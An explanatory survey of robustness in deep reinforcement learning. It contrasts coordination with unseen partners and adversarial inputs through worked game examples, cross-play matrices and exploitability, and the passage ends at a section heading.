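# Robustness of deep reinforcement learning agents to unseen partners, and how it differs from robustness to adversarial inputs

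## What can change around a trained agent?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to control an agent, such as a robot, a character in a game or a piece of software. The agent tries actions and receives a number as a reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that brought more reward more likely. Agents trained this way have done well against human experts in Go, Dota and StarCraft.

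Deep reinforcement learning agents often do badly when something differs from training. An agent may work well with the partners it trained with and then fail with a new partner that isn't trying to make it fail. It may also fail when someone alters its observations to make it act badly, sometimes with changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the first failure a lack of robustness to unseen partners and the second a lack of robustness to adversarial inputs. Because both are called robustness, it is easy to assume that an agent with one kind also has the other.

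### Policies, returns and frozen weights

In the standard model of reinforcement learning the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, the state changes (partly by chance) and the agent receives a reward. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks actions from what it has observed. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and it usually gives a probability for each action instead of a single choice. Training searches for a policy with a high expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run, with later rewards counting for less:

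return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. The best policy is to keep stepping right. Its expected return is about 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the first cell, which is further from the reward.

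Most agents see only part of the state. In an example from *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024), a driving agent has cameras and sensors but no complete picture of the city. Its policy then has to draw on the history of what it has seen and done, so designers typically give it a network with memory.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, describe the common case as a model deployed with static weights. They add that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. A frozen policy with memory can still respond differently to a slow partner and a quick one, if training taught it to tell them apart, but the rule that maps its observation history to actions no longer changes.

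### Adding other agents

When several agents share an environment, the model becomes a stochastic game. At each step, every agent picks an action based on its own observations, the combination of actions determines the probability of each next state, and each agent receives its own reward. Every agent other than the trained agent is a co-player, called a partner if it shares the trained agent's goal and an opponent if its goal conflicts.

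Games differ in how the players' rewards relate. In a common-payoff game, everyone receives the same reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games, which game theorists class as "general-sum", lie between these. In the prisoner's dilemma, the usual example, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

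A co-player's unexpected mistake helps the agent in a zero-sum game but hurts both players in a common-payoff game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the zero-sum game, the agent chooses the branch that secures 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the common-payoff game, the agent heads for a branch worth 8, expecting its partner to choose well, but the partner blunders and both get 1, the worst result available.

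### A fixed co-player is part of the environment

Suppose that a co-player's policy stays fixed. The agent picks action a in state s, the co-player picks action b with some probability that depends on s, and the state then changes. The agent has no control over the second and third of these events, so they can be merged into one random change of state:

T′(s′ | s, a) = the sum, over every action b, of π(b | s) × T(s′ | s, a, b)

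T gives the probability of each next state s′ under the rules of the game, π is the co-player's policy, and T′ gives the probability the agent faces. Averaging the agent's reward over b in the same way leaves an ordinary single-agent problem. Garrido-Merchán states this as an exact result. Replacing the co-player therefore amounts to replacing the environment, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

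How much the replacement matters depends on the game. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt the stag get 4 each. A player who hunts the hare gets 3 regardless, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 1. The best choice is therefore the stag with a partner who always hunts the stag (4 rather than 3) and the hare with one who always hunts the hare (3 rather than 1). If the partner hunts the stag with probability p, hunting the stag scores 1 + 3p on average, so the best choice switches from hare to stag when p passes two thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, played once, the best choice doesn't depend on the partner, because defecting scores more against both a cooperator (5 rather than 3) and a defector (1 rather than 0).

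If a co-player has a memory that the agent cannot see, the agent's problem is only partially observable. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (Knott, Carroll and colleagues, 2021) similarly treats the other agents' policies as a hidden variable of the state. The reduction also fails while the co-player is still learning, because the environment that the agent is adapting to keeps changing. It is therefore exact for two frozen networks but only approximate when the partner is a person who is still getting used to the agent.

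Researchers have used the same reduction to train both partners and opponents. Carroll and colleagues built a model of a human player into the environment and trained an agent to work well with it. Gleave and colleagues built a frozen agent into the environment and trained an opponent to beat it. The two tasks are mathematically the same kind of problem, but with different rewards.

### Best responses and self-play

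A best response is a policy that earns the highest expected return against a given co-player policy. There may be several, so *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) defines the best response as a set of policies. By the reduction, training that fully succeeds against one fixed co-player produces a best response to that co-player, but the objective does not reward doing well with any other co-player.

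A lot depends on where the training co-players come from. Training with people is slow and expensive, so a common substitute is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies or past versions of itself. According to Samvelyan, self-play provides a natural curriculum because the opponent improves along with the agent. In cooperative games, the term also covers a team of separate policies that train together. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) uses it in that sense and defines the self-play score as the expected return such a team earns when its members play with each other.

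A score of that kind depends on both players. Garrido-Merchán gives a zero-sum example in which one player has an expected return of 6.71 from the starting state against a particular fixed opponent. The player could guarantee at most 4.74 against an opponent that plays a best response. The difference comes from the fixed opponent's poor play, and nobody could detect it from logs of the two playing each other. Evaluators have to change the co-player to measure how good one policy is by itself.

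### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the research on unfamiliar partners uses two cooperative games. One is Overcooked, which Carroll and colleagues adapted for research from a video game about running a kitchen. Two players control chefs on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, then put it on a dish and serve it. Every soup served earns both players 20 points. Each chef can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. Both players see the whole kitchen.

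The original version has five layouts, and each makes coordination hard in its own way:

- Cramped Room is so small that the chefs easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages puts one chef in a better position to fill pots and the other in a better position to deliver.
- Coordination Ring makes the chefs travel between opposite corners without blocking each other.
- Forced Coordination divides the kitchen so that neither chef can serve a soup alone.
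- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across the counter over carrying them round it.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the group tries to build one stack per colour in ascending order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared information tokens on a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. The group loses one of its three lives for each wrong play. A perfect game scores 25, and losing all three lives scores zero, although much of the earlier research instead counted the cards played up to that point.

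Bard and colleagues calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to identify every card that needs playing. Players therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content. Someone told that a single card is red may conclude that it is safe to play, because there was little other reason to mention it. That inference works only if the partner follows the same convention when giving hints. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) contrast Hanabi, which depends on reasoning about what other players believe and intend, with the original Overcooked, where nothing is hidden.

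### Changes by chance and changes by design

After training, an agent may face a different physical environment, different observations or a different co-player. Each can change by accident, or because somebody chose the change to do harm.

Research on generalisation with a single agent usually studies random physical changes. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) randomly varies properties such as gravity or friction but keeps the reward function fixed. "Zero-shot" means that the agent gets no practice in the new conditions. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses that restriction to distinguish the problem from transfer learning and meta-learning, which typically allow several episodes for adjustment. Physical changes can also be deliberate. Gleave and colleagues cite work in which an adversary pushes a simulated robot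 or varies the friction during training to make the robot's policy more robust.

The best action can depend on whether chance or an adversary picks the change, even when the range of possible changes is the same. Garrido-Merchán compares two actions that each yield 10 if they succeed and nothing if they fail. Action A succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and action B with a probability of exactly 0.7. If the midpoint of 0.75 is a fair estimate, A is worth 7.5 and B is worth 7, so A is better. If an adversary sets A's probability, A is worth 6, so B is better. More data about how A does on average would not settle which action to choose, because the second calculation uses A's worst case instead of its average.

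An agent's observations can change while the world stays the same. A new camera or colour scheme does this by accident, and *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes one line of work in which the random draw affects only the observations. An adversarial input is an observation that someone has deliberately altered, usually within a small limit, to make the agent act badly. Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classifies methods by which part of the decision problem varies, and groups random and adversarial changes to observations together. This grouping is convenient for comparing techniques, but it leaves out who chose the change, which was the only thing that mattered in the example of A and B.

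When an unfamiliar co-player makes an agent fail, it is usually by accident. Knott and colleagues, for example, imagine Overcooked partners who are still learning the game, who insist on delivering every soup themselves, or who have walked away from the keyboard. A hostile co-player tries to make the agent fail, but it can only take actions that the environment allows. Gleave and colleagues point out that a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving around, but cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear.

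Hostility is harder to make sense of in a common-payoff game, because a partner who tries to make the team fail has in effect stopped sharing the goal. Knott and colleagues note that an adversary with full control of the partner in Overcooked could stand at the serving point, and the team would score nothing however well the agent played.

These changes overlap. A pedestrian's movements reach the car as observations, and a partner with odd habits can leave plates where the agent has never seen one. By the reduction, a new co-player with a fixed policy is a new environment. This overlap gives some reason to expect a single underlying skill, and Samvelyan groups new environments, unusual inputs and new co-players under robustness. But in the example of A and B, the better choice against chance was the worse one against an adversary, so it is unclear whether an agent that copes with one of these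 changes will cope with another.

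## How does meeting a stranger differ from being attacked?

A stranger and an attacker can behave in exactly the same way. A partner standing in a doorway may be lost or may be blocking it on purpose, and the agent's return is the same either way. The difference is in how the situation came about, and that affects which situations should count when scoring an agent's robustness.

Researchers use three main scores. From here on, π is the trained agent's policy, σ is its co-player's policy, and U(π, σ) is the agent's expected return when the two play together.

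### Three scores for one policy

Partner generalisation is usually an average. Suppose the agent will meet partners from some population, none of whom took part in its training, and D(σ) is the probability of meeting partner σ. Then:

average return of π = the sum, over every σ, of D(σ) × U(π, σ)

*A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis, 2025) tests agents with a set of partners kept hidden during training, giving each partner equal weight. "Ad hoc teamwork" is a common name for cooperating with unfamiliar partners without prior arrangement.

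Someone has to supply the distribution D, which is difficult. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that finding the distribution of opponents can require too many resources to be practical, and that it may not exist. Even a good estimate can go out of date because, as Knott and colleagues observe, people often change their behaviour once an agent is in use. Villin and colleagues stress that a policy that is optimal for one distribution has no performance guarantee under another.

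A worst-case score needs no probabilities. It needs only a set C of co-player policies that the agent might meet:

worst-partner return of π = the smallest U(π, σ), over every σ in C

A maximin policy for C is one whose return with its worst partner is as high as possible. Villin and colleagues show that an adversary can do no more damage by mixing several partners than by picking the worst one, because an average of several returns is never lower than the lowest of them.

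The remaining score keeps one partner, σ₀, and changes what the agent observes. In each state s, an adversary replaces the true observation with an altered one, ν(s):

worst-observation return of π = the smallest U(π∘ν, σ₀), over every ν such that |ν(s) − s| ≤ ε in every state s

Here π∘ν means the agent applies its usual policy to the altered observation. The bars stand for the largest change to any single number in the observation, such as the brightness of one pixel, and ε is the limit on that change. For simplicity, the formula covers only the case where the agent would otherwise see the whole state.

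*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) developed the theory behind this score for a single agent. The theory also applies to a game with a fixed partner, since such a partner is part of the environment. In their model, the adversary changes what the agent observes but not the true state. A wrong GPS reading doesn't move a car, but the car may steer into a wall because of it. They restrict the adversary to a set of allowed observations because the problem can become trivial if it can show the agent anything. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) uses the version with ε, where a larger ε means a stronger adversary.

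### Who chooses the change, and from what

The table compares the three scores on four points. The last row describes an adversarial policy, a co-player that an attacker has trained to make one frozen agent fail.

| | What varies | Who chooses it | Size of the allowed set | Chooser's knowledge of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | The partner's policy | Chance, or whoever assembles the test partners | Any population with known probabilities | None |
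| Worst-partner return | The co-player's policy | A hypothetical adversary | Anything from a few policies to every legal one | Complete |
| Worst-observation return | The agent's observations | A hypothetical adversary | Every observation within ε of the true one | Complete |
| Return against an adversarial policy | The opponent's policy and, through it, the victim's observations | An attacker | Every policy that uses legal actions | Usually partial |

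An adversary can do damage even when the allowed set of observations is tiny. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked agents that played four Atari games from images with pixel brightness between 0 and 1. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 cut the agent's score by at least half. A change that small disappears when the image is converted to the usual 256 brightness levels. They also tried limiting the total change across the image, which let the adversary change a few pixels a lot. In Pong, the adversary drew a fake ball below the real one. An adversary's strength therefore depends on how distance is measured as well as on ε.

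Sets of partners have no equally natural scale. Villin and colleagues propose one: in each state, add up the differences between two partners' action probabilities, then take the state where the total is largest. Suppose that every partner the agent will meet lies within ε of some training partner. They prove that the worst-partner return of a maximin policy then falls by less than

½ × ε × T² × the largest reward in one step

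where T is the number of steps in the game. The bound grows with the square of T because small differences in behaviour lead to different states, where they do further damage. It is loose even for short games. In their prisoner's dilemma of three rounds, with rewards of up to 5 and ε at 0.5, it permits a fall of 11.25. The maximin policy's worst return with the training partners was only 3, so the bound guaranteed nothing, although the worst return with the test partners also turned out to be 3.

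"Complete" knowledge in the table is an idealisation. To find the true minimum, one would have to know what the agent does in every situation. Attackers in experiments usually know less:

- Huang and colleagues compared attackers who had the network's weights with attackers who had to practise on a different network. The attacks got weaker as the attackers knew less, though they often still worked.
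- Gleave and colleagues let the attacker see as many of the victim's actions as it liked, but not the weights.
- Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, let the attacker run the victim's network on any input, again without access to the weights.

An attacker with limited knowledge or computing power may miss the worst case, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that an agent is robust. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least as bad as the failure it caused.

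Adversarial policies are a borderline case between bad partners and altered observations. The attacker is a co-player and can only make legal moves, so formally this is a worst-partner problem with a very large set C. But the attacks that Gleave and colleagues found worked through the victim's observations. In a game where the attacker has to block a runner, it won without ever standing up, but it almost always lost to a runner that couldn't see it. No ε limits this kind of change to the observations. An opponent's actions can also change the true state of the game, as Zhang and colleagues note about two-player games in general.

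Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because, in a collaborative game, even the optimal policy may be exploitable. A small example shows why.

### A game with two conventions and a safe option

Two players each make one choice at the same time, and both receive the same payoff. The agent picks L, R or S, and the partner picks L, R or X.

| | Partner plays L | Partner plays R | Partner plays X |
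|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays L | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent plays R | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Agent plays S | 4 | 4 | 4 |

L and R are conventions, like driving on the left or the right. S is a safe option that never earns a high reward, and X is a move that defeats both L and R.

Suppose the agent trained with a partner who plays L and learned to always play L. Its self-play score is 10. If new partners are equally likely to play L or R, its average return is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. Its worst-partner return is 0. An agent that always plays S gets 4 on all three measures, so it scores lower than the L player in self-play and on average, but higher in the worst case.

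If the agent plays S with probability s, it earns 4s against X, which is at most 4. So no policy can have a worst-partner return above 4 while X is allowed. Only the policy that always plays S reaches 4, which makes it the maximin policy.

If the allowed set no longer includes X, the agent earns 10l + 4s with a partner who plays L and 10r + 4s with one who plays R. Their average is 5(l + r) + 4s, which equals 5 − s. The lower of two numbers can't be higher than their average, so the worst-partner return is at most 5. It reaches 5 only when s is 0 and l and r are both ½, so the maximin policy is now an even mix of L and R.

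Both calculations used the same payoffs and criterion. Removing one partner policy from the allowed set changed the best policy from one that never plays L or R to one that plays only L or R. Calling an agent "robust in the worst case" therefore means little unless the reader knows which cases were allowed.

The average return also depends on X, but more gradually. If a fraction x of partners play X and the others are evenly split between L and R, an agent that plays L earns 5(1 − x) on average, so the safe option S is better only when more than one partner in five plays X. Another criterion is regret, the gap between the best score attainable with a given partner and the score the agent gets. With X allowed, the largest regret is 6 for S (with a partner who plays L or R) and 5 for the even mix. No policy can get below 5, so the even mix minimises the largest regret whether or not X is in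 the set.

The calculation for the even mix assumes that the partner knows the agent's probabilities but not the result of the random draw. A hostile partner who saw the agent's move first would hold the mix to 0 without needing X, by playing R whenever the agent played L and L whenever it played R. S would still earn 4. The best policy can therefore also depend on what the chooser knows.

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a similar example in which two players try to choose the same lever. Matching on any of several levers earns a reward of 1.0, and matching on one other lever earns 0.9. Partners trained by self-play will have settled on various 1.0 levers, so the best response to them is to pick one of those levers at random. If the partner is also trying to coordinate with a stranger, both players should choose the 0.9 lever because it is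 the only one that stands out. The best policy depends on which kind of partner is expected, even though neither kind is hostile.

The game can also include altered observations. Suppose that before each move the agent sees a lamp, which is dark (brightness 0) if the partner is about to play L and lit (brightness 1) if the partner is about to play R. One agent plays L when the brightness is below 0.5 and R otherwise. Another does the same with a threshold of 0.05. Both earn 10 with every partner who plays L, R or any mix of the two, so testing them with such partners cannot distinguish them.

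If an adversary can shift the brightness by at most 0.1 while the partner keeps playing L half the time and R half the time, the agent with the threshold of 0.5 still earns 10. The other agent plays R whenever the adversary raises the brightness from 0 to 0.1, so its return drops to 5. An agent that ignores the lamp and always plays L is unaffected by any change to its observations, but it earns nothing with a partner who plays R.

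So an agent can cope with unseen partners and still be vulnerable to altered observations, or the other way round. How often this happens in trained networks has to be measured. Zhang and colleagues give a comparable example with one agent and three states. The policy that is best without an adversary gets no reward once an adversary shows it the wrong states, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still gets some reward.

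### Partners who ruin the game

If S is removed from the game, every policy earns 0 against X. The worst-partner return can't rank agents in that case, because it is 0 whether an agent has mastered both conventions or learned nothing. The partner who stands at Overcooked's serving counter has the same effect. This is the saboteur problem, and it arises in any common-payoff game where one player can block all progress.

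The problem also affects training. In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) explain that the maximin objective for a common-payoff game rewards the adversary for sabotage, which conflicts with the aim of the game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* describes an example from Overcooked's Cramped Room, where agents trained to score low with certain partners stood in front of the plate dispenser so that the partner couldn't finish a dish.

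Researchers therefore restrict the set of allowed partners in several ways. Villin and colleagues assume that the agent's choice of policy makes some difference with every partner. This rules out the saboteur at the serving counter but not X in the full game, because an agent facing X earns 4 with S and 0 with L. Chaudhary and colleagues allow only partners that a generative model can produce. They train the model on recorded games between cooperative simulated agents and then freeze it, so the adversary can search among the model's partners but cannot retrain the model to produce saboteurs.

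*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* instead requires the partner to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best response to at least one policy the agent could have. This changes nothing in a zero-sum game, since the opponent's best response is already to make the victim lose. In a common-payoff game, it excludes partners whose behaviour would make no sense with any agent.

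One weakness of the rule is that it keeps moves that only tie for best. In the game above, all three partner moves score 4 against an agent that always plays S, so X counts as a best response to S and stays in the set. If X scored 3.9 against S instead of 4, it would be excluded. Ties can also occur in Overcooked. In the Forced Coordination layout, neither chef can serve a soup alone, so every policy scores zero with a teammate who never moves, and blocking the counter is as good a response as any other.

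A partner can drastically lower an agent's score even when saboteurs are excluded. The same paper describes a search for a rational partner that would do badly with an agent that scored 240, or twelve soups, in self-play in Cramped Room. The score fell to 4.6 with the partner this search found. The two chefs got in each other's way because the agent played as if they would move round each other clockwise, but this partner went anticlockwise, which is sensible with another chef who does the same.

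The right restriction on the adversary is hard to choose because it depends on whom the agent will meet. Restricting the adversary too little allows partners nobody could work with, but restricting it too much may exclude people who are merely unusual. Knott and colleagues warn that training with a restricted adversary may not carry over to real people.

### What an equilibrium guarantees in a zero-sum game

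In a two-player zero-sum game, a hostile opponent is an ordinary opponent who plays well, so it makes sense to prepare for the worst case over all opponents. Rudolph and colleagues describe worst-case guarantees as the standard answer when nobody knows the distribution of opponents.

Matching pennies is the simplest illustration. Two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. The agent wins 1 from the opponent if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the agent shows heads with probability p and the opponent does so with probability q, the agent's expected return is

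(2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

In matching pennies, the agent wins 1 if its coin matches the opponent's and loses 1 if it doesn't. An agent that shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of 0.2 per game to an opponent who always shows tails. If it shows heads half the time, it breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who knows its policy.

When both players choose heads with probability ½, neither can gain by changing policy alone. A pair of policies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium policy guarantees its player an expected return of at least the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. The value of matching pennies is 0.

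A game may have more than one equilibrium. Suppose that each player in matching pennies may use either a copper or a silver coin, and only the side shown, heads or tails, affects the result. One training run might produce a pair of policies that always use copper, and another a pair that always use silver. If a copper player then meets a silver player, neither is worse off.

Murhekar and Sharma (2023), in *Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Matrix Games Repeated Until Collision*, give a short proof that this holds for zero-sum games in general. Let f be the first player's payoff, and let (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) be two equilibria. In the first equilibrium, player one can't gain by switching to x₂ and player two can't gain by switching to y₂, so

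f(x₂, y₁) ≤ f(x₁, y₁) ≤ f(x₁, y₂)

The same reasoning about the other equilibrium gives

f(x₁, y₂) ≤ f(x₂, y₂) ≤ f(x₂, y₁)

Together, the two lines start and end with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. Murhekar and Sharma also show that the mixed pairs (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) are equilibria. This makes equilibrium policies from separate training runs interchangeable.

Neither property holds in common-payoff games. In the game with L, R and S, both players choosing L is an equilibrium with a payoff of 10, and so is both choosing R. But an L player from one run and an R player from another get 0 together. An equilibrium policy also doesn't guarantee its equilibrium payoff, since L gets 10 with one partner and 0 with another. Different equilibria can also have different payoffs. The players get 5 if both mix evenly between L and R, and 4 if the agent plays S and the partner plays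 X, and both cases are equilibria because neither player can do better by changing alone.

According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), outside two-player zero-sum games, players who follow different equilibria can get an arbitrarily bad result, even if each equilibrium is good for everyone. With three or more players, this can happen in competitive games too. Garrido-Merchán describes a common mathematical shortcut that hides the problem by treating a common-payoff game as a single-agent problem, in which one planner picks both players' actions. The shortcut gives the right optimal score, 10 in the example, but loses the information about which of several optimal combinations each player will choose on its own.

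In zero-sum games, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum return, which can be well below what the agent could have won. In matching pennies, for example, the equilibrium policy only breaks even against an opponent who shows heads 75% of the time. Always showing heads would earn 0.5 per game, but it would lose 1 per game to an opponent who noticed and switched to tails. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, define the gain forgone as the return of a best response to the actual opponent minus the value of the game.

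In matching pennies, gain and risk rise in proportion, so a player who wants half the possible gain must take half the risk. In other games, a player can get the same share of the gain with less of the risk. Li and Huang computed policies for Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, by assuming that the opponent partly follows a known flawed policy and otherwise plays freely. Against one opponent that made small errors at many decision points, such a policy captured 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the risk of a full best response. The balance of gain and risk varied a lot between opponents.

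### Exploitability

That risk is what researchers call exploitability. It is the amount by which a best-responding opponent does better than the value of the game:

exploitability of π = the opponent's highest expected return against π − the opponent's expected return at equilibrium

In matching pennies, an agent's exploitability is |2p − 1|, where p is the probability that it shows heads. This is 0 for a fair coin, 0.2 for an agent that shows heads 60% of the time, and 1 for an agent that always shows the same side. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that a policy is an equilibrium exactly when its exploitability is 0. An agent that isn't at equilibrium is still guaranteed an expected payoff of at least the value of the game minus its exploitability.

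Some games favour whoever moves first, so Rudolph and colleagues use a version of exploitability that averages over both seats. An agent with an exploitability of 0 then at least ties on average with any opponent, if it plays each seat half the time. They add that in complex games, an agent with low but positive exploitability still tends to win reliably in practice.

Exploitability is hard to measure because it requires finding the best response to the agent. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that compute this exactly, in under two minutes, for five games, including Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a version of Liar's Dice, where players can face millions of distinct situations. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible states, too many for an exact calculation. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed training an opponent against the frozen agent and using its result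 as an estimate. Wang and colleagues point out that such an opponent gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better one may exist.

The usual definition of exploitability covers only two-player zero-sum games. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* extends it to games with more players, where it applies to a set of policies, one for each player. A similar extension to common-payoff games, measuring what a player could gain by changing its policy while the others keep theirs, would not show whether an agent can work with strangers. Two agents that both play L would have an exploitability of 0, since neither can improve on 10, but each would earn nothing with a partner who plays R.

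## How is robustness to unseen partners measured?

Researchers cannot test an agent with every partner it might meet, so they pair it with agents from other training runs, hidden sets of programmed partners, people, or networks trained to imitate people. They may also place it in hand-written situations.

Most of the resulting scores are averages, which can hide rare failures. Suppose an agent scores 10 with 95 of 100 partners and 0 with the other five. Its average is 9.5 and its median is 10. Only a tail score, such as the average over the worst 5% of partners, or the worst-case score reveals the failures, since both are 0 here.

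### The cross-play matrix

The easiest way to get unseen partners is to run the same training program several times with different random seeds, which determine the network's starting weights and the chance events during training. In a two-player game, each run produces a policy for each seat. Researchers pair the first player from every run with the second player from every run and put the average returns in a table called a cross-play matrix. The diagonal entries are self-play scores, because both players come from the same run. The other entries are cross-play scores.

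Take four training runs of the game with L, R and S from the previous section. Suppose that runs 1 and 2 settled on L, and runs 3 and 4 on R:

| | Second player from run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player from run 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Run 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The usual summary is the gap between the two kinds of entry:

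gap = mean of the diagonal − mean of all other entries

The diagonal has a mean of 10. Four of the other twelve entries are 10 and eight are 0, so their mean is 3.33 and the gap is 6.67.

The mean of 3.33 doesn't match the score of any pair, because each pair scores either 10 or 0. The result also depends on luck when there are few runs. If each of the four runs is equally likely to settle on L or R, all four will settle on the same convention one time in eight, and the matrix will show no gap. Wolski and colleagues found that real cross-play scores also tend to cluster around several values, so researchers need enough seeds to see all the clusters.

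A small gap doesn't show that agents cooperate well, so the cross-play score matters too. Four runs that all learned the safe option S would fill the table with 4s and have a gap of 0. Agents that pick L or R at random during training do better, averaging 5 with each other over many pairings.

### The laser-tag experiment

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) presented an early version of this matrix in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* and called the effect joint-policy correlation. They trained pairs of agents in small grid worlds. Each agent learned independently, treating the other as part of its environment, and saw only 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind.

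In their game of laser tag, an agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, which sends the other agent back to a starting position. Each entry in the matrix is the two players' combined return, averaged over 100 episodes of 1,000 steps. On one small map, pairs that had trained together scored an average of 30.44, and pairs from separate runs scored 20.03. Lanctot and colleagues expressed the gap as a share of the self-play score:

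(30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44 = 34.2%

The runs differed only in their random seeds. On a larger map, where the agents saw less of what was happening, the score fell 71.7%, from 20.15 to 5.71.

The loss was close to zero in two other games. In one, the agents only collected apples, and they scored 147.34 with training partners and 146.89 with others, a loss of 0.3%. In the other, both agents earned a point once both had reached their destinations, and the loss was 2.2%. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these tasks don't require coordination. That suggests the laser tag agents were failing because they had adapted to one another, not just because something was new.

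Laser tag is an odd test of cooperation, since agents score by shooting each other. The matrix adds up both players' points, so the fall shows that they made fewer successful tags in total, but not which player got worse.

The destination game also shows why the gap can mislead. Lanctot and colleagues also trained agents there with a mixture of policies. These agents scored 90.15 with training partners and 91.49 with others, so they lost nothing. The independent learners had a small gap, but they still scored higher with partners from other runs, at 106.32.

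### What different seeds leave out

Agents trained in separate runs of the same program share a network design, settings and author, while a real stranger might share none of these. Wolski and colleagues explain that the ideal test would have several teams each implement a training method from the same description, then pair the resulting agents. That costs too much, so researchers have almost always used a single implementation with different random seeds.

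In August 2026, researchers tested whether this shortcut gives misleading results. They used Other-Play, a training method that discourages agents from making arbitrary choices between equivalent options, in Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They made 22 implementations by varying details that two programmers might reasonably handle differently, such as the network type, the learning-rate schedule and how the starting weights are drawn. They trained each implementation with eight seeds, producing 176 policies.

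Eleven implementations were discarded because their self-play scores averaged below 5. Agents that can't play the game will do badly with anyone, which would obscure the effect of incompatible conventions. Among the remaining 11, the average cross-play score was 4.89 (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) between seeds of the same implementation and 4.85 (4.75 to 4.94) between different implementations. Pairing agents from different implementations therefore caused no measurable loss beyond that caused by pairing different seeds.

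Wolski and colleagues calculated these intervals using each seed in only one pairing per implementation. The usual method pairs every seed with every other, so the same policy appears many times and the scores aren't independent. In one of their implementations, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weak. In a full matrix of pairings, each weak policy would lower the scores in a whole row and column.

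This result supports the shortcut, but the evidence is narrow. The experiment covered one game, one coordination method and one underlying learning algorithm. One team produced all the variants, and the 11 it kept all used networks with memory. Agents from separate teams might differ more. Both partners had always trained with Other-Play, so the result doesn't show how an Other-Play agent would do with a partner trained another way.

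Some researchers pair agents trained by different methods. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports this as "held-out" cross-play, alongside self-play and ordinary cross-play. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), AI coding agents write policies for Hanabi and Yokai as computer programs. Each agent works in isolation and can test its program only with copies of that program. The researchers then pair programs from separate runs and have each pair play in both seat orders. This is an easy substitute for using independent teams, although programs written by the same AI model may share its tendencies. These scores are again averages over pairs.

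### Hidden partners and Melting Pot

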